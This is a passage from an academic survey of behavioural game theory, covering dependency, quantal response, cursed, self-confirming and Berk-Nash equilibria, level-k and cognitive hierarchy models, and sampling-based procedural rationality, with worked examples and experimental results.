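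This explains why team reasoners avoid the circle, but not when people become team reasoners, which makes the theory difficult to test. If two players choose High, they may have reasoned as a team, or each may have expected the other to choose High. Radzvilas (2016), in *Strategic Interdependence, Hypothetical Bargaining, and Mutual Advantage in Non-Cooperative Games*, concludes that team reasoning convincingly explains how a certain type of person finds outcomes that are good for everyone, but does not settle how people in general coordinate. He concludes the same about *hypothetical bargaining*, a rival theory by the psychologists Jennifer Misyak and Nick Chater, in which players work out what they would agree to if they could negotiate, then act on it.

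The best outcome for the group can also be unclear. Adding up payoffs requires comparing one person's utility with another's, and expected utility theory provides no common unit. Radzvilas and Jurgis Karpus therefore developed a measure of mutual advantage that avoids such comparisons. Even with an agreed measure, two outcomes may be equally good, as in the game of heads or tails. A team then needs a focal point as much as separate individuals do, although its members can at least ask which rule would help them match most often.

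### Treating one choice as evidence of another

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposed a different way to give up separate planning. His players have coherent probabilities and choose the act with the highest expected utility, but each may believe that the other's act is correlated with her own. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had already developed a version of decision theory in which the probability of a state can depend on the act, whereas Savage's formula uses the same P(s) for every act.

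Spohn applied the idea to the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Colman illustrates with an illegal drug deal. The buyer and seller agree to leave their envelopes, one with money and the other with drugs, in separate litter bins at the same time. Each can cheat by leaving nothing.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Other leaves envelope | Other leaves nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Leave envelope | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Leave nothing | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

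Each gets 1 more by cheating, whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to cheat. They then get 2 each, instead of the 3 each they would get if neither cheated.

Suppose the buyer thinks the seller will leave the drugs with probability c if she leaves the money, and with probability d if she doesn't. Leaving the money is worth 3c + 1(1 − c) = 1 + 2c, and cheating is worth 4d + 2(1 − d) = 2 + 2d. She should leave the money if c exceeds d by more than 1/2. With c = 0.9 and d = 0.2, for example, leaving the money is worth 2.8 and cheating is worth 2.4.

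A *dependency equilibrium* is a probability distribution P over combinations of everyone's acts in which every act a that a player might take is at least as good for her as any alternative b, by this method of calculation:

Σ P(others' acts | a) · uᵢ(a, others' acts) ≥ Σ P(others' acts | b) · uᵢ(b, others' acts)

If P(b) = 0, then P(others' acts | b) is undefined. Spohn defines it by treating P as the limit of distributions that give every act positive probability.

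The condition for a correlated equilibrium is almost the same, but it has P(others' acts | a) on both sides. A player who considers switching from a to b then assumes that the others will act as before, whereas in a dependency equilibrium she changes her prediction of what they will do. The device that helped the drivers in Chicken does not give a dependency equilibrium, because a driver expects 7 when he drives on and only 4 when he yields. He would never yield if he took his own driving on as a sign that the other would yield.

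Mutual honesty in the drug deal passes the test. If both players are certain to be honest, each expects a payoff of 3. Neither expects to gain by cheating as long as she thinks that, if she cheated, the other would be honest with probability at most 1/2. In later work with Radzvilas and Gerard Rothfus, Spohn describes the players' beliefs as "entangled".

The obvious objection is that the buyer's decision cannot affect what the seller has left in a distant bin. Whether or not the drugs are there, she is better off keeping her money. Her honesty may be a sign that the seller is honest too, but it does not cause the drugs to be there, just as pushing down a barometer's needle does not cause a storm.

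Spohn agrees that neither act causes the other. He argues that both can have a common cause, because the players have influenced each other's thinking, and that a player who reflects on her whole situation should take this into account. The argument is more plausible for people who have dealt with each other for years than for strangers who have had no contact. Strangers might still think alike, but once the buyer knows how she is inclined to act, she may learn nothing new about the seller by actually leaving the money.

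Dependency equilibria also do little to solve Hi-Lo. Every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium, because the players may believe that their choices are unrelated. Both players can therefore still choose Low, and each is right to do so if she thinks the other would match her on High no more than half the time. To rule this out, Spohn's players would need a reason to believe that High is more likely to be matched, and Colman's players could not justify that belief either.

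## Equilibrium models in which players err or hold wrong beliefs

Colman asked how a player in Hi-Lo could arrive at a probability that the other would choose High. Game theorists usually leave that question open and look for an equilibrium, in which everyone's beliefs already fit what everyone does. Nagatsu and Lisciandra (2021), in *Why is behavioral game theory a game for economists?*, think this helps to explain why psychologists changed decision theory so much and game theory so little. Psychologists want to know how people form beliefs, and an equilibrium describes only where that process ends.

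When Nash equilibrium predicted behaviour poorly, many economists kept the idea of equilibrium but relaxed other assumptions. In some of their models, players know how the others behave but don't always choose the best action. In others, players choose the best action given beliefs that are wrong in a specific way.

### Better responses

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, proposed an equilibrium in which players choose better acts more often than worse ones and expect the same of others. The idea comes from experiments on perception. People asked which of two lights is brighter seldom make mistakes when the difference is large, but do little better than chance when it is tiny. Similarly, players in this equilibrium are less likely to choose the worse of two acts when the difference in expected utility is larger.

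Most applications use the *logit* rule. If EU(a) is the expected utility of act a, a player chooses it with probability

P(a) = exp(λ · EU(a)) / Σ_b exp(λ · EU(b))

where the sum runs over all her acts. The number λ measures her precision. At λ = 0 she chooses at random, and as λ grows she comes closer to always choosing the best act. With λ = 0.05 and payoffs in cents, she picks an act worth 10 cents more than its only alternative 62% of the time, and one worth a dollar more 99% of the time. Expensive mistakes are therefore rare.

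The expected utilities in this formula depend on what the other players do, and their choices depend in the same way on hers. A *quantal response equilibrium* is a set of choice probabilities such that, if every player expects the others to choose with those probabilities and responds by the rule, everyone does choose with them. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such an equilibrium always exists and that it approaches a Nash equilibrium as the errors shrink.

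### Matching pennies

In 2001, Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt published the results of a game that people played once, for these payoffs in cents:

| Matching pennies | Column chooses Left | Column chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row chooses Top | 80, 40 | 40, 80 |
| Row chooses Bottom | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, each player chooses each act half the time. Goeree and Holt then raised Row's payoff when she chooses Top and Column chooses Left from 80 to 320, and changed nothing else. In the new equilibrium Row still chooses Top half the time, although one would expect her to choose it more often. Her probabilities have to keep Column indifferent, and Column's payoffs are the same as before. Column's probabilities do change, because they have to keep Row indifferent. If he chooses Left with probability q, Top is worth 320q + 40(1 − q) to Row and Bottom is worth 40q + 80(1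 − q), and these are equal at q = 1/8.

In a further version, Goeree and Holt lowered the 80 to 44. The results were:

| Row's payoff for Top and Left | Top: Nash | Top: observed | Left: Nash | Left: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

Nash equilibrium does fairly well for Column throughout. For Row it is right only in the symmetric game.

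Quantal response equilibrium correctly predicts that Row will choose Top more than half the time in the 320 game. If she still chose Top half the time, Column would be indifferent and would choose Left half the time, making Top worth 180 to Row and Bottom only 60. So she must choose Top more often. Column then has a reason to choose Right, which makes Top less attractive, but he has that reason only while Row chooses Top more than half the time. With λ = 0.05, they settle at 82% for Top and 22% for Left. At those rates, Top is worth about 30 cents more to Row than Bottom, and Right is worth about 25 cents more to Column than Left, and the logit rule converts these differences into the same 82% and 22%.

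The fit is far from perfect. If both players have the same λ, the model predicts that Row will choose Top at most about 85% of the time in this game, whatever the value of λ, but 96% of the subjects chose it. To match both observed figures, Row's λ would have to be about six times Column's. McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber met a similar problem in 2000 and allowed λ to differ between players. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, instead added risk aversion and found that this explained behaviour in a variety of such games very well. Their estimates of risk aversion had some support from outside these games, since they were close to estimates from auctions and from choices between lotteries.

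Players in quantal response equilibrium have coherent and correct probabilities for one another's acts, and they weight outcomes in the orthodox way. They don't maximise, so this is a non-expected-utility model of choice. But the logit rule also describes a player who adds a random amount to the expected payoff of each act and then chooses the act with the highest total, provided that the random amounts follow a particular distribution. If these amounts are errors in her calculations, she fails to maximise expected utility, but if they are passing tastes that only she knows about, she does maximise it and just looks erratic to everyone else. Observed choices alone can't settle which she is doing. Some economists derive the same rule by assuming that paying attention takes effort.

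### Fitting anything

The logit rule restricts the distribution of the random amounts. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that without enough restriction, any pattern of behaviour in any finite game can be a quantal response equilibrium, provided each act has some chance of being chosen. Random amounts that average zero for every act can always be found to produce the pattern. This remains true if the amounts have to be independent of one another, or if they have to follow the same distribution for every act. Imposing both requirements together does rule out some patterns.

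Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, show how this works for one person choosing between payoffs of 1 and 2. Suppose the payoff of 2 has no error, while the payoff of 1 has an error of +2 nine times in ten and −18 otherwise, so that the error averages zero. Nine times in ten, the worse option appears to be worth 3, and she chooses it. With errors like these, the theory could have explained 4% of subjects choosing Top in the 320 game just as well as 96%. A good fit to a single game is therefore evidence for the theory only if the researcher restricted the errors in advance.

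Goeree and colleagues responded by placing conditions directly on the choice probabilities. In a *regular* quantal response equilibrium, every act has some chance of being chosen, and the probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs. An act becomes more likely if its expected payoff rises while the others stay the same, and acts with higher expected payoffs are more likely than acts with lower ones.

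In the 320 and 44 versions of matching pennies, these conditions allow only about a fifth of the possible combinations of choice probabilities, so the theory could easily have failed. In the 320 game, Row must choose Top more than half the time if the probability of Left is above 1/8, and less than half the time if it is below 1/8. Column must choose Left less than half the time if the probability of Top is above 1/2, and more than half the time if it is below 1/2. Both requirements hold only if the probability of Top is above 1/2 and that of Left is between 1/8 and 1/2. By the same reasoning, the 44 game requires the probability of Top to be below 1/2 and that of Left to be between 1/2 and 10/11. Goeree and Holt's subjects met these conditions in both games.

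Haile and colleagues agree that these conditions can be tested, but the conditions exclude some reasonable behaviour. Suppose a driver in Chicken can yield by braking or by swerving, with the same result, and that yielding is as good as driving on. He might well yield half the time, sometimes by braking and sometimes by swerving. But a regular quantal response equilibrium requires three equally good acts to be equally likely, so it predicts that he yields two-thirds of the time. The prediction therefore depends on whether the modeller counts yielding as one act or two.

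Researchers also disagree about how the theory is used. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, call the objection irrelevant because almost every application assumes that errors are independent and identically distributed. They add that researchers normally use one model for all versions of an experiment. Haile and colleagues found that papers typically estimated a new λ for each version, and cite a 2004 study in which a fixed distribution of errors predicted poorly across different games. If λ has to change from game to game, researchers can use the theory to describe results afterwards but not to predict behaviour in a new game.

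Errors may also come from beliefs. Friedman (2019) combines the choice rule of regular quantal response equilibrium with beliefs about other players' behaviour that vary at random but are right on average.

### The takeover problem

A firm is worth V to its owner, who knows V, and 1.5V to a buyer, who knows only that V is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The buyer makes a single offer, and the owner accepts it if it is at least V. How much should the buyer offer?

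The average firm is worth 75 to her, so an offer of 60 looks profitable. But the owner accepts 60 only if V is 60 or less. The firms she can buy for 60 are worth 30 to their owners on average and 45 to her, so she loses 15 on each. In general, an owner accepts an offer of b with probability b/100, and the firm is then worth an average of 0.75b to her. Her expected profit is

(b/100) × (0.75b − b) = −b²/400

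and the best offer is 0.

In experiments, people offer much more than this. Bidders make a similar mistake in auctions for something that is worth the same to everyone, such as the right to drill for oil. The winner tends to be whoever overestimated its value most, and bidders who forget this pay too much. Economists call this overpayment the *winner's curse*.

Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin's *cursed equilibrium*, from 2005, models people who make this mistake. A fully cursed buyer knows how often owners accept each offer and what firms are worth to her on average, but she treats the two as unrelated. She believes her expected profit is (b/100) × (75 − b), so she offers 37.5 and expects to make about 14. But the 37.5% of owners who accept sell firms worth only about 28 to her on average, so she loses about 9.4 per purchase, or 3.5 per offer. The model also allows for partly cursed buyers.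 A buyer who gives equal weight to the correct calculation and the cursed one still offers 30.

The same mistake can make offers too low. If V ranges from 80 to 180, the right offer is 160, but a fully cursed buyer offers only 137.5. She overlooks that a higher offer attracts better firms, which makes it worth paying more here. *Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) cites a 1994 experiment by Charles Holt and Roger Sherman, who varied the range of V and found offers that were too high in some versions and too low in others. Optimism or a desire to win could explain the high offers but not the low ones.

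In Holt and Sherman's experiment, a computer played the owner, using a strategy the buyers knew. The buyers erred by failing to draw a conclusion from that strategy. They had no rational opponent to outguess, so their errors don't support von Neumann and Morgenstern's claim that other people's choices are unlike the weather.

### Why people miss it

Whether a cursed buyer still maximises expected utility depends on what she believes. If she actually believes that an owner is as likely to sell a valuable firm for 37.5 as a worthless one, her belief is false but coherent, and she is maximising expected utility, as was the insurer who misjudged the taxicab evidence. But Cohen and Li cite a 2025 experiment by Nagel and colleagues that counts against explaining cursed behaviour by false beliefs. The subjects bid against computers that copied their own past bidding, so it is hard to see how they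 could have been mistaken about their opponents' strategy.

Alternatively, the buyer may know that the owner will never sell for less than V but not use it when she values a purchase. In that case no single set of probabilities fits everything she believes, as with the students who misjudged Linda.

In *Limited Belief Propagation and Contingent Thinking*, Ellis and Spiegler (2026) describe how this could happen. They draw a situation as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and assume that people reason from their information by following the arrows, forwards or backwards, a few steps at a time. People may take fewer steps from an event they only imagine than from one they have observed. In the takeover problem, arrows run from the offer and from V to the owner's answer. The buyer works out how likely the owner is to accept. She should then imagine that he has accepted and reason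 back to V, but she doesn't take that step, so her belief about V stays the same.

Ellis and Spiegler's account also explains why people in experiments come closer to the rational strategy in open auctions than in sealed-bid ones. In a sealed-bid auction, a bidder has to imagine winning, infer that her rival bid low, and infer from this that he had discouraging information. In an open auction, where the price rises until only one bidder is left, she can see her rival's bid and needs to infer only what he knew. Ellis and Spiegler also show that being able to follow longer chains of inference doesn't always make a person's beliefs more accurate.

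### Cursed without equilibrium

Cursed equilibrium assumes that a buyer knows exactly how often owners accept each offer. This is awkward because she could learn it only by making or watching a great many offers, and by then she should have noticed that she was losing money. Experience reduces the winner's curse in the laboratory, but slowly. In a 1989 experiment, managers of construction firms who bid for contracts as part of their jobs did no better than students.

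Cohen and Li therefore keep the mistake and drop the requirement that players know how others behave. They adapt Bernheim and Pearce's procedure of repeated deletion so that each round keeps every act that looks best to a cursed player under at least one belief about the acts that remain.

In one of their examples, conditions in a market are good with probability 3/4 and bad otherwise. Player 1 can see the conditions and enters only if they are good, because entering is worth 1 to her in good conditions and −1 in bad ones. Player 2 can't see them. Staying out is worth 0 to her, and entering is worth 1 if player 1 enters too. If she enters alone, she loses 1 in good conditions and 5 in bad ones. Since she will be alone only when conditions are bad, entering is worth 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 5 = −1/2, and she should stay out. A cursed player 2 also expects to be alone a quarter of the time, but she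 assumes that conditions will still be good with probability 3/4 when she is. She puts her expected loss from entering alone at 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 5 = 2, so entering seems to be worth 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 2 = 1/4, and she enters.

This prediction doesn't require either player to have experience of the game, because player 1's best act doesn't depend on player 2, and player 2 can work it out. The takeover problem needs one more assumption, because a buyer who was certain that the owner would refuse everything could reasonably offer any amount. Cohen and Li therefore require players to give every act of the others some chance in the first round. With this condition, their theory predicts the direction of Holt and Sherman's main results, whereas the same procedure with ordinary best responses is inconsistent with those results. Level-k models also don't assume equilibrium, but they place the bias in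 a player's starting assumption about the others.

### Beliefs that nobody tests

Some false beliefs survive any amount of experience because the players never do anything that would test them. Suppose two business partners each take home 4 a year. Either can send their agreement to an arbitrator, who will award 10 to one of them and nothing to the other. Each partner thinks there is an 80% chance that the arbitrator would favour the other. Each therefore expects to get only 2 on average from arbitration, so neither asks for it, and they never find out what the arbitrator would have done.

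The partners can't both be right. Whatever the arbitrator is likely to do, at least one of them has an even chance or better of winning, so her true expected payoff from arbitration is 5 or more. In a Nash equilibrium she would know this and go to the arbitrator. But both partners are maximising expected utility given their beliefs, and nothing they observe contradicts those beliefs.

In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, each player's strategy is a best response to her beliefs, and her beliefs agree with everything she observes when all players follow their strategies. Her beliefs may still be wrong about what she would have seen if she had acted differently. According to Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, Pierpaolo Battigalli introduced the idea in 1987, and Drew Fudenberg and David Levine did so independently in 1993.

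The set of self-confirming equilibria thus depends on what players can observe. For example, a buyer faces firms with V between 80 and 180. She knows how often owners accept each offer, but is convinced that acceptance is unrelated to a firm's value. If she learns the value of every firm, including those she fails to buy, she finds that they are worth 195 to her on average and offers 137.5, as in cursed equilibrium. If she learns only the value of the firms she buys, she can settle at an offer of 112. The firms she buys at that price are worth 144 to her on average, and 112 would be the best offer if all firms were worth 144 on average. Her purchases are therefore consistent with her belief, although offering 160 would raise her average profit from about 10 to 16.

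Learning only from her purchases helps the same buyer when V ranges from 0 to 100. She first offers 37.5, finds that the firms she buys are worth only 28 to her on average, and cuts her offer to 14. The firms she buys at that price are worth less than 11 on average, so she cuts it again. Her offers approach the best offer, 0, although she never understands why it is best.

### When the truth is not an option

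A person can also keep a false belief that her evidence does contradict, if every alternative she considers is false too. Suppose that in a large population of drivers playing Chicken, 70% yield. A newcomer is sure that the figure is either 50% or 90%, and at first thinks these equally likely. Of the first 100 drivers she meets, 70 yield. This would be surprising in either case, but it is over 1,200 times more likely if the figure is 50% than if it is 90%. By Bayes' rule, she becomes almost certain that it is 50%.

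She believes that 50% of drivers yield, so she thinks yielding is the better choice and does so. The true figure is 70%, which makes driving on slightly better, by 4.9 to 4.8. If 70% of drivers share her belief, and the other 30% know the true figure and drive on, then 70% do yield and nobody sees a reason to change.

Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo called this kind of outcome a *Berk-Nash equilibrium* in 2016, partly after the statistician Robert Berk, who had studied where Bayesian beliefs end up when no available model is true. Each player has a set of models of how the outcomes of her acts arise. She believes only in those closest to the truth, and her strategy is a best response to that belief. If P(y) is the true probability of an observation y and Q(y) is its probability in a model, the distance of the model from the truth is

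Σ_y P(y) · ln[P(y) / Q(y)]

For the newcomer, this measure is 0.08 for the theory that half of drivers yield and 0.15 for the theory that 90% do, so she comes to believe the first theory. The observations depend on what the players do, so a player's own strategy can affect which theory seems closest to the truth.

The newcomer obeys all of Savage's axioms and updates by Bayes' rule. She errs because, like the cook with the theory about Tuesday's eggs, she gave the truth a prior probability of zero. Both Berk-Nash and self-confirming equilibrium therefore keep the assumption that players maximise expected utility and drop only the assumption that their beliefs are accurate.

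Formenti considers players who suspect that all of their models may be wrong and look for acts that would still do reasonably well if so. Such players don't rely on a single probability for each state, so they depart from expected utility in their beliefs. This affects even players whose working model is correct. Formenti shows that, for such players, a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium need not be self-confirming. In Chicken's mixed equilibrium, for example, each driver is indifferent only because the other yields with probability exactly 2/3. A driver who worries that this figure may be too high prefers to yield, so the mixed equilibrium no longer holds.

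## Models of step-by-step reasoning and rules of thumb

People playing a game for the first time have had no chance to learn how others play it, so a model that assumes they already know is hard to defend. Some economists have therefore stopped requiring players' beliefs to match what others do. In some of their models, each player thinks a few steps ahead of a naive opponent and then chooses the best action, while in others, players follow a rule of thumb and hardly think about their opponents.

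### Guessing two-thirds of the average

In one game, each player writes down a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. If the others choose at random, their average will be about 50, so a player should write 33.3. But if the others all reason this way, she should write 22.2, and if they all reason one step further, 14.8. The only equilibrium is for everyone to write 0. Otherwise, whoever wrote the highest number could improve her chances by writing a lower one.

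The *level-k model* supposes that each player stops somewhere along this chain. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player the best response to level 1, and so on. If level-0 players write 50 on average, a level-k player writes 50 × (2/3)ᵏ.

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, had 67 people play this game in groups of 15 to 18, with a prize of 20 German marks (about $13) in each of four rounds. In the first round the average was 36.7. Nobody wrote 0, and only 6% wrote a number below 10. Almost half of the answers were close to 33 or 22, with few in between, and at most a tenth reflected three or more steps of reasoning. The target, two-thirds of the average, was 24.5, so a player who followed the theory and wrote 0 would have been much further from it than one who wrote 33.

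Repeated deletion also leads to 0, but it starts from 100. Two-thirds of the average can't exceed 66.7, so nobody has a reason to write more than that. If everyone knows this, nobody has a reason to write more than 44.4, and so on. To see where people start, Nagel had 51 other people aim for four-thirds of the average. Deletion rules out nothing in that game, whereas a chain that starts from 50 leads to 66.7 and then 88.9. The median answer was 66, close to the first step in that chain.

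Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson proposed a similar model in the mid-1990s. In their experiments with other games, people took one or two steps of reasoning or played the equilibrium strategy.

The level-k model also gives an answer in Hi-Lo, where Colman's players could find no reason to choose High. If level-0 players pick either option with equal probability, everyone at a higher level chooses High. They avoid circular reasoning because they never ask what a rational opponent would do.

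### Players who expect a mixture

A level-5 player believes that everyone else is at exactly level 4. In the guessing game she writes 6.6 and almost certainly loses, so thinking further has made her beliefs worse. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, avoid this by letting each player expect a mixture of all the levels below her own. They assume that the share of players at level k is

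f(k) = e^(−τ) · τᵏ / k!

which is the Poisson distribution. The number τ is the average level. The formula follows if each further step is harder than the last, in such a way that the ratio of level-k players to level-(k − 1) players shrinks in proportion to 1/k. For a new game Camerer and colleagues suggest τ = 1.5, which puts 22% of players at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2, 13% at level 3 and 7% higher up.

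Each player knows the relative numbers of the players below her but overlooks everyone at her own level or above. A level-2 player therefore thinks that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. She expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and writes 26.7. The two models give these guesses:

| Level | Level-k model | Cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 50 | 50 |
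| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 22.3 |

In the cognitive hierarchy model, the average guess across the whole population is 33.5, so the target is two-thirds of that, or 22.3. The deepest thinkers correctly predict how the others will guess, and they don't choose 0 because they know that most people won't.

The models also differ in Chicken. A level-1 driver thinks the other is equally likely to yield or drive on, so yielding is worth 4 to him and driving on 3.5, and he yields. In the level-k model, a level-2 driver is sure the other will yield, so he drives on. A level-3 driver yields, and higher levels keep alternating. In the cognitive hierarchy model with τ = 1.5, a level-2 driver expects 80% of the others to yield, so he drives on. But a level-3 driver expects only 55% to yield, and driving on is better only above two-thirds,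 so he and everyone above him yield. Overall, 64% of drivers in this model yield, close to the equilibrium's 67%, although only level-0 drivers choose at random.

Nagatsu and Lisciandra describe a result that astonished Daniel Kahneman and that step-by-step reasoning may explain. In an experiment he ran with two economists, 15 people decided separately, without communicating, whether to enter a market that had room for only some of them. Within a few rounds, the number who entered was nearly always close to the market's capacity. Kahneman wrote that "to a psychologist, it looked almost like magic", especially as the players' explanations of their own strategies made little sense. In Camerer and colleagues' model, deeper thinkers behave as if they moved later, and fill the gaps that shallower thinkers leave. The model also predicts that slightly too many people will enter small markets and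 too few will enter large ones, as happens in experiments.

A player could also use these theories to decide what to do. For five sets of experiments, Camerer and colleagues calculated how much more than the subjects someone would have earned by choosing the best response to each theory's forecast. With the cognitive hierarchy forecast, a player would have made between 17% and 71% of the extra earnings available to someone who knew how the others would play. With the equilibrium forecast, a player would have made at most 39%, and in one set would have earned less than the subjects did.

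### Who chooses the levels?

A critic can object that the researcher decides what level-0 players do, and that everything else follows from that choice. Camerer and colleagues themselves call random choice at level 0 a "placeholder assumption". In Hi-Lo, a different assumption about level 0 could make everyone at a higher level choose Low.

The distribution of levels is also flexible. The Poisson formula has only one parameter to estimate, τ, but the estimates ranged from 0 to 4.9 across 24 groups that played versions of the guessing game, with a median of 1.3. They were close to 0 for students at a community college and 3.7 for game theorists. In three of Stahl and Wilson's games, many people chose an equilibrium strategy that no number of steps leads to. The best-fitting value for those games was τ = 0, at which the model assumes that everyone chooses at random.

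If the same person is at level 1 in one game and level 3 in another, her level only describes what she did, and we can't use it to predict what she will do next. But the changes may have a cause, since in one version of the guessing game the estimate of τ was about twice as high when the stakes were $4 per player in each round as when they were $1.

Alaoui and Penta (2016) built a model on this idea in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*. In it, a player takes another step of reasoning if its value to her at least equals its cost. The cost depends on her ability, and the value on the game's payoffs. *Cognitive sophistication and deliberation times*, which extends the model, describes the value as essentially the largest gain one more step could bring.

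In one game used to test models of step-by-step reasoning, two players each name a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens. A player who names exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of at least 20 tokens. If both name the same number, each gets 10 extra. Someone who ignores the other player names 20. One step of reasoning leads to 19, the next to 18, and so on down to 11, where the chain stops.

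Suppose a player has reasoned as far as 18, and a third step would be worth the effort only if it could gain her more than 30 tokens. If the bonus is 20, changing her number could gain her only about 20 tokens, so she stops. If the bonus is 40, she could gain about 40, so she takes the third step and arrives at 17.

She may not act on everything she has worked out. If she thinks her opponent will take only one step and name 19, she names 18, although she could have reasoned further. Against someone she considers cleverer, she names 17, because she can't reason any further. A level-k player, by contrast, always believes the others think less deeply than she does.

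Alaoui and Penta divided their subjects into two groups, by field of study in one version and by test score in the other, with labels that suggested different skill at such games. They then varied the reward for reasoning correctly and the group the opponent came from. Subjects played as if they had taken more steps of reasoning when the reward was larger and when they believed their opponents were more sophisticated. The opponent's group mattered more when the reward was smaller. In a further treatment, subjects played against numbers that members of the other group had chosen when facing one another. The results suggested that people also consider what their opponents believe about them.

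These findings are evidence against the complaint that levels change arbitrarily, and they are a reason not to treat someone's level in a single game as a measure of her ability. Because nobody can directly observe the effort a step of reasoning takes, the basic model predicts only the direction in which play will shift. To get sharper predictions, Alaoui and Penta assumed a formula for the value of reasoning and fitted one free parameter to one of Goeree and Holt's 2001 games. They report that the model then predicted behaviour in the other games well.

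The modeller is still free to choose where the reasoning starts. In the token game, 20 is the obvious number to name without thinking, but other games may have no obvious choice.

### Good maximisers with simple beliefs

In both the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models, players above level 0 still maximise expected utility given their beliefs about the others. These models drop the assumptions that rationality is common knowledge and that beliefs are correct.

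That can change behaviour a great deal when players have private information. Camerer and colleagues discuss a bet on which of four equally likely states has occurred. One player wins whatever the other loses, and the bet goes ahead only if both accept it.

| State | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 receives | 32 | −28 | 20 | −16 |
| Player 2 receives | −32 | 28 | −20 | 16 |

Player 1 learns only whether the state is in {A, B} or {C, D}. Player 2 learns whether it is A, D, or in {B, C}. She will refuse the bet if she knows that the state is A. So if player 1 knows that it is A or B, he can only lose by accepting, and he refuses. Player 2 can work this out, so when she knows that the state is B or C, she knows the bet will go ahead only in C, where she loses. She therefore refuses too. Player 1 then has nothing to gain by accepting when he knows that the state is C or D, because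 the bet would go ahead only in D.

If rationality is common knowledge, the two players never bet. But a level-1 player 1 who knows that the state is A or B sees an even chance of winning 32 or losing 28, and accepts. In an experiment Sovik reported in 2000, 77% of people in that position accepted in the first round. The cognitive hierarchy model with τ = 1.5 predicts only 46%, which is a poor estimate but much closer than the 0% predicted under common knowledge of rationality.

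### Learning without deeper thought

Nagel's players saw all the numbers and the average after each round, and they wrote lower numbers as the game went on. By the fourth round, the median in each group that aimed for two-thirds of the average was between 3 and 10. When Nagel counted steps from the previous round's average instead of from 50, the most common depth was two steps in every round after the first, so the falling numbers don't show that players had learned to think more steps ahead.

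She found that a simpler rule described the changes better. Players think of their number as a fraction of the previous round's average. If that fraction was too high to win, they lower it in the next round, and if it was too low, they raise it. About 73% of the changes went in the direction this rule predicts. Players who follow it don't need to predict what others will do or work out a best response.

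### Trying each act once

*Games with Procedurally Rational Players* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1998) models a player who may know only which actions are available to her, and not how her payoffs depend on what others do. She tries each action once and then sticks to the one that did best. Someone new to a town might choose a route to work this way, and reject the best road because she happened to try it on the day of a baseball game.

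Suppose that newcomers to a large population of drivers learn to play Chicken this way, and that a share p of the population yields. A newcomer yields to one random opponent, which earns her 6 or 2, and drives on against another, which earns her 7 or 0. If the second opponent yields, she gets 7 and prefers driving on, whatever she got from yielding. If he drives on, she gets 0 and prefers yielding. So she becomes a yielder with probability 1 − p. The share of yielders stays the same only if p = 1 − p, so half of the drivers yield, compared with two-thirds in the mixed equilibrium. They crash in one encounter in four instead of one in nine, and their average payoff is 3.75 instead of 4.7.

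This result depends only on how the drivers rank the four outcomes. If driving on against a yielder were worth 100 instead of 7, only 2% would yield in the mixed equilibrium, but half of these drivers would still yield. The size of the payoffs matters if the drivers try each act more than once and compare totals. With the original payoffs and two trials of each act, 58% yield, and the share approaches two-thirds as the number of trials grows.

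Osborne and Rubinstein say that their player still optimises given her beliefs, since she chooses the act with the best result. But she forms a separate belief about each act. If one opponent yielded when she drove on and another drove on when she yielded, she compares 7 with 2, although no single opponent could have given her both results. She doesn't estimate how likely the others are to yield, so she has no probability with which to calculate an expected utility, and the model departs from expected utility in both how she forms beliefs and how she chooses.

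Such players may even choose an action that is worse than another no matter what the others do. In one of Osborne and Rubinstein's examples, two people each own two books. Each values her own books at 1 apiece and the other person's at 3, and decides how many to give away with no promise of getting any in return. Keeping both is always best for her, so a maximiser gives nothing. Giving nothing is also an equilibrium under the sampling procedure, but in another equilibrium people give one book 28% of the time and two books 20% of the time. A newcomer may receive two books when she tries giving one away and none when she tries keeping both, so giving one looks better to her. These mistakes leave everyone better off, with an average of about 3.4 each instead of 2.

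More careful sampling can therefore make players worse off. Osborne and Rubinstein describe another game in which everyone's payoff falls as players try each act more often, because they get better at finding the act that is best for each player individually but worst for everyone when all choose it.

Rubinstein prefers to think of the trials as happening in the player's head, where she connects each act with a result she has seen or can imagine. This interpretation lets the procedure apply to games that people play only once, but makes the procedure harder to believe when the game's structure is easy to see. In a short version of the *centipede game*, player 1 can stop at once, for payoffs of 1 to himself and 0 to player 2, or pass the move to her. If he passes, she can stop, for 0 and 3, or continue, for 2 each. She should obviously stop if she gets the chance, yet under the sampling procedure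 she plans to continue about 41% of the time. Her trial of "stop" may have met an opponent who had already ended the game, leaving her with 0, while her trial of "continue" brought her 2. She fails to notice that her plan matters only if player 1 has passed her the move. Osborne and Rubinstein concede that their solution makes sense in this game only if neither player understands how the game works.

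## Players with non-expected-utility preferences

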